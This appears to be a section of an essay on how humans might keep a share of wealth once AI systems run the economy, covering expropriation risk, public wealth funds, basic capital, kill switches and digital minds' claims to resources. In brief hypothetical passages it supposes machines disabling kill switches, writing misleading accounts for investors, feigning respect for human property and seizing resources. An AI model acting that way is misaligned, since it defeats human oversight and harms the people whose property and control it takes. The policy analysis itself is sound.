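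Whoever understands a new industry best can also keep more of what it earns. If a landlord thinks a field is worth £10,000 a year because that is what farmers pay, someone who knows that a factory there would make £100,000 can rent it for £11,000 and keep the difference. Investors would be in the landlord's position if AI systems ran businesses that no human fully understood. If the systems lawfully kept a fifth of a 10% return on human capital, this would cost humans 2% of their wealth a year, which over a century has the same effect as the theft in the table. Faster growth would increase the loss, and at a 20% return the same one-fifth cut would reduce the human share from 90% to under 2% over a century.

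Shareholders already find it hard to control managers, who know much more about the company and care much more about each decision. An investor who owns a tiny part of 500 companies has little reason to study any of them. If AI systems also wrote the accounts and news reports she relied on, she might never learn that one of these companies had sold a valuable patent too cheaply. She would still have the right to sue, but she wouldn't know she had a reason to.

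The history of the aristocracy offers owners some reassurance, because many of its descendants are still rich and most of them live more comfortably than their ancestors did. Better AI could also help owners. If people can build systems that reliably serve them, each investor could have one read every contract, vote her shares and look for new investments. This would remove most of the managers' advantage, but only if the system served her interests rather than those of its developer or the company's founders, and was roughly as capable as the systems it was checking.

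Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, discuss whether people without jobs would need to control capital or only receive income from it. Workers can strike, but people living on government payments have nothing comparable to withhold. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many people who can't work. They suggest such payments can be stable because rich citizens police each other, with everyone's taxes partly funding a legal system that catches people who don't pay.

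They also point out that the same reasoning could justify having no policy and trusting robot owners to make each other give to charity. Nobody seems to propose this, because a shock or a new bargain among the owners could end the giving. Taxes have the advantage of existing institutions, but those institutions could also change if the owners no longer feared anyone else.

### If history speeds up

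Bostrom and Shulman think that faster machines could make upheavals more frequent. If wars, revolutions and expropriations keep happening after about the same amount of social change, and machines produce that change much faster, then one person might live through a great many of them. With an average of $\lambda$ expropriations a year, occurring independently, the chance of avoiding all of them for $t$ years is

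$$e^{-\lambda t}$$

If expropriations happen on average once a century, the chance of avoiding one for 50 years is 61%. If change happens ten times as fast, the chance falls to 0.7%. To get back to 61%, people would need institutions ten times as stable as the historical ones, with an average of one expropriation per thousand years' worth of change at the historical pace.

The calculation assumes that the rate of upheavals depends on how fast machines think rather than on calendar time. That is plausible for a cyberattack or a financial panic, but other causes, such as elections, harvests and building a robot army, are slower. If only half of the causes sped up tenfold, there would be 5.5 expropriations per century, and the chance of going 50 years without one would be 6%.

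It also assumes that the risk is the same everywhere. Suppose half of all countries never expropriate anyone and the other half do it twice a century. The average is still one per century, but at ten times the pace, an owner in a randomly chosen country has a 50% chance of keeping their property for 50 years. Unequal risk is probably closer to the truth, since Russian landowners were expropriated in the twentieth century and British landowners generally were not. But a country that was stable among humans might not be stable among machines. Not every expropriation affects every owner, so an individual's chances would be somewhat better than these figures, even in an unstable country.

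Bostrom and Shulman conclude that humans will need "ultra-stable" peace and protection for property, and that AI might make this possible. A government could have machines enforce its constitution. Because the machines would never age and could be copied exactly, their commitment to the constitution wouldn't fade over generations, though the same method could also make a tyranny permanent.

If humans and machines each distrusted an enforcer built by the other side, humans could design one and let the machines inspect it. This avoids the danger of a cleverer designer hiding a flaw, but it works only if humans can build a capable enough enforcer.

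### What the remedies require of an enforcer

Governments could try to give humans a secure share in several ways. Korinek suggests a regular subsistence income, land reserved for humans, or intervention to steer technology. Trammell and Ho compare proposals by how much control over capital each gives citizens. These proposals also differ in what an enforcer has to do.

| Remedy | What the enforcer has to do |
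|---|---|
| Subsistence income | Collect taxes every year and raise payments as land and energy get more expensive |
| Land reserved for humans | Keep machines off the land and prevent sales to them |
| Public wealth fund | Protect one very large set of investments, and make sure citizens benefit from it |
| Universal basic capital | Protect millions of small holdings and their voting rights |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Stop machines from disabling the switches, and people from misusing them |

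In theory, a tax on land can support as many humans as owning a share of it. In the example with 200 machines, humans own 56% of the land, which supports 100 people. If machines owned all the land but paid a 56% tax on their land rent, and the government gave the money to humans, the same 100 people could live on it. Korinek and Stiglitz favour taxing land because the tax can't reduce the amount of land. But the government would have to collect the tax from the machines every year, whereas if humans owned their share, it would only have to keep others off their land.

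The payments also have to keep up with the prices of what recipients buy. Suppose a person receives £20,000 a year and spends half of it on food, housing and power. If the prices of these rise 6% a year and other prices stay the same, she needs about £42,000 after 20 years to live as well as before. A government that raised payments in line with the average price of everything, including cheap machine-made goods, could leave her much poorer without cutting her income.

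Reserved land would protect people from rising prices, because they would already own what they needed. Korinek and Stiglitz expect many humans to want to sell it, because humans are less patient than machines, and because machines could earn more from the land and would offer more for it. They therefore suggest restrictions on selling land to machines, and permanent rights for humans to use a certain amount of energy, which people can't accumulate as they can land.

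The losses under the Dawes Act give some support to limits on sales, though no such limit could have stopped the government from taking the "surplus" land. A ban on selling can also hurt the owners, since someone with a field worth millions might be unable to pay for an operation.

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a set of policy ideas (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). According to The Decoder, the fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and the wider economy and give every citizen a stake. OpenAI acknowledged that the gains from AI could otherwise concentrate in a few firms like itself. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* supports broader ownership because, as human labour loses value, most new wealth will go to people who "own the robots".

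Futurism objects that the fund would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry, when the government could instead expand existing programmes such as unemployment insurance. Spreading the investments across the whole economy would reduce this risk. And if AI companies produced most of a country's income, unemployment insurance would depend on taxing those companies, so a bust would reduce its funding too.

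A wealth fund can still receive dividends from a company that moves abroad, while a tax authority may find it hard to collect from that company. The fund also gives the state a shareholder's vote. But like a human household, a fund's share of total wealth shrinks if it pays out money that machines would have reinvested. At the rates in the century-long example, a fund that started with 10% of all wealth and paid out 3% of its assets a year would own about 0.5% after 100 years. The fund would also be an easy target, because a single law or a few corrupt managers could redirect all of it.

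Universal basic capital would give the investments to citizens directly. Nobody could take all of them by capturing one fund, but each person would have little power or information to defend her own. Trammell and Ho consider why the state might give people investments rather than cash they could use to buy shares. One reason is that people used to living on wages may save too little. Another is that widespread ownership also protects people who own nothing, by making it harder for a few to dominate politics. The state may also be able to buy some investments more cheaply, or invest in private companies that small investors can't.

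The most extreme version would attach a switch to some of the machinery so that its owner could shut it down or even destroy it. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that this sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous, but it would give owners something like a worker's ability to strike. It also depends less on courts, since an owner could stop a factory without a judge's help. But a criminal who stole enough switches could hold a city to ransom, and machines with other goals would have a strong reason to disable the switches or build factories without them.

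Governments have to steer technology before they apply the other remedies, while they can still control what developers build. They might, for instance, encourage machines that use little land. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that anyone could halt AI progress altogether, partly because someone working unnoticed in a garage might make the decisive advance.

None of these policies would work if machines could take what they wanted. Korinek and Stiglitz compare humans facing a superintelligence to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults. If an enforcer is strong enough to protect humans, I think a mixture of reserved land and broadly held capital is probably safer than an income alone. People would still have something if one year's payment failed to arrive, and no single vote or bad investment would take everything they have.

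### Whether machines could deserve a larger share

So far the aim has been to keep as many resources as possible for humans. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider whether machines might have a just claim to some of them. They assume that some future machines will be conscious or matter morally for another reason. Such machines might get much more well-being than humans from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries".

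A machine could be a super-beneficiary, meaning that it gains far more well-being than a human from the same resources, because it needs few resources to run, thinks very fast, or can feel much greater pleasure than any human. In one example, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, which is 120 times as many months of life. Someone who wanted to maximise total well-being would give the energy to the machines, and would give them everything once humans were no longer useful.

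Many people would reject this conclusion because they don't think need alone entitles anyone to other people's property. On their view, a person may give her house to someone who would enjoy it more, but she doesn't have to, and the state may not take it for that reason. Shulman and Bostrom reply that ordinary ideas about fairness still pose a problem.

Suppose a government pays each of 100 million humans a basic income of £10,000 a year, for a total of £1 trillion. If 900 million digital minds qualify too, the same budget gives everyone £1,000, which is too little for a human to live on. The government could pay humans more because they cost more to support, but then it would have to explain why a human's need counts for more than the needs of the many machines it could support instead. It could also limit copying, for example by making whoever creates a digital mind pay a deposit to support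 it. Shulman and Bostrom think this would be fair if we would accept the same rule for humans who could have a baby every few minutes.

Humans might also claim priority as members of an existing community, much as countries help their own citizens more than they help foreigners. But some machines would belong to the same community, and people might have closer ties to an AI they worked with every day than to a stranger on another continent. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other groups. The comparison is reasonable for a machine with the same abilities and experiences as a human, but less so for one with a very different mind, although those differences could also favour the machine.

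In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. If total well-being is what matters, this would be almost as good as giving machines everything. They think it could also be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything, because the economy would be so much larger. If humans own nearly everything today, total wealth would have to grow 10,000-fold before a 0.01% share equaled what they have now. At 10% a year, that would take about 97 years.

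The compromise doesn't work if it applies separately to every kind of resource. Humans would then get about 15,000 square kilometres of the Earth's land, slightly more than the area of Northern Ireland. They would need a much larger share of the Earth, and could accept a much smaller share of everything else. This might be possible because, as Bostrom and Shulman point out, nearly all resources, even within the solar system, are in space. But existing property law hardly covers space, and whoever gets there first could become strong enough to ignore claims on Earth.

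In their later work, they suggest several minimum shares for humans, with less confidence in the larger ones. One is a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe for each person, or about 0.0008% in total for 8 billion people. Another is for existing humanity to control perhaps 10% of everything. The second is more than 10,000 times the first, so the principle of compromise leaves a great deal to bargain over.

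People could avoid some of these claims by not creating super-beneficiaries. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has similarly argued that we have reason not to create "posthumans" whose needs would outweigh our own. But anyone who thinks it is good to create happy lives would see not creating them as an enormous loss. The problem would also remain if a company created them anyway, because they would then have needs.

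Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that are happy and want to uphold human property rights. Many people would object to genetically engineering children to support their parents' privileges, and designing machines this way may be no better. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences. Developers have to give a machine some preferences, so there is no natural default to leave alone. They may also be able to design a machine that respects human property without inner conflict, whereas an engineered child might suppress other desires and suffer for it. This would make the arrangement easier to defend, but developers would have to instil respect for human property very reliably. If the machines only appeared to respect it, humans would have created a majority able to take their property.
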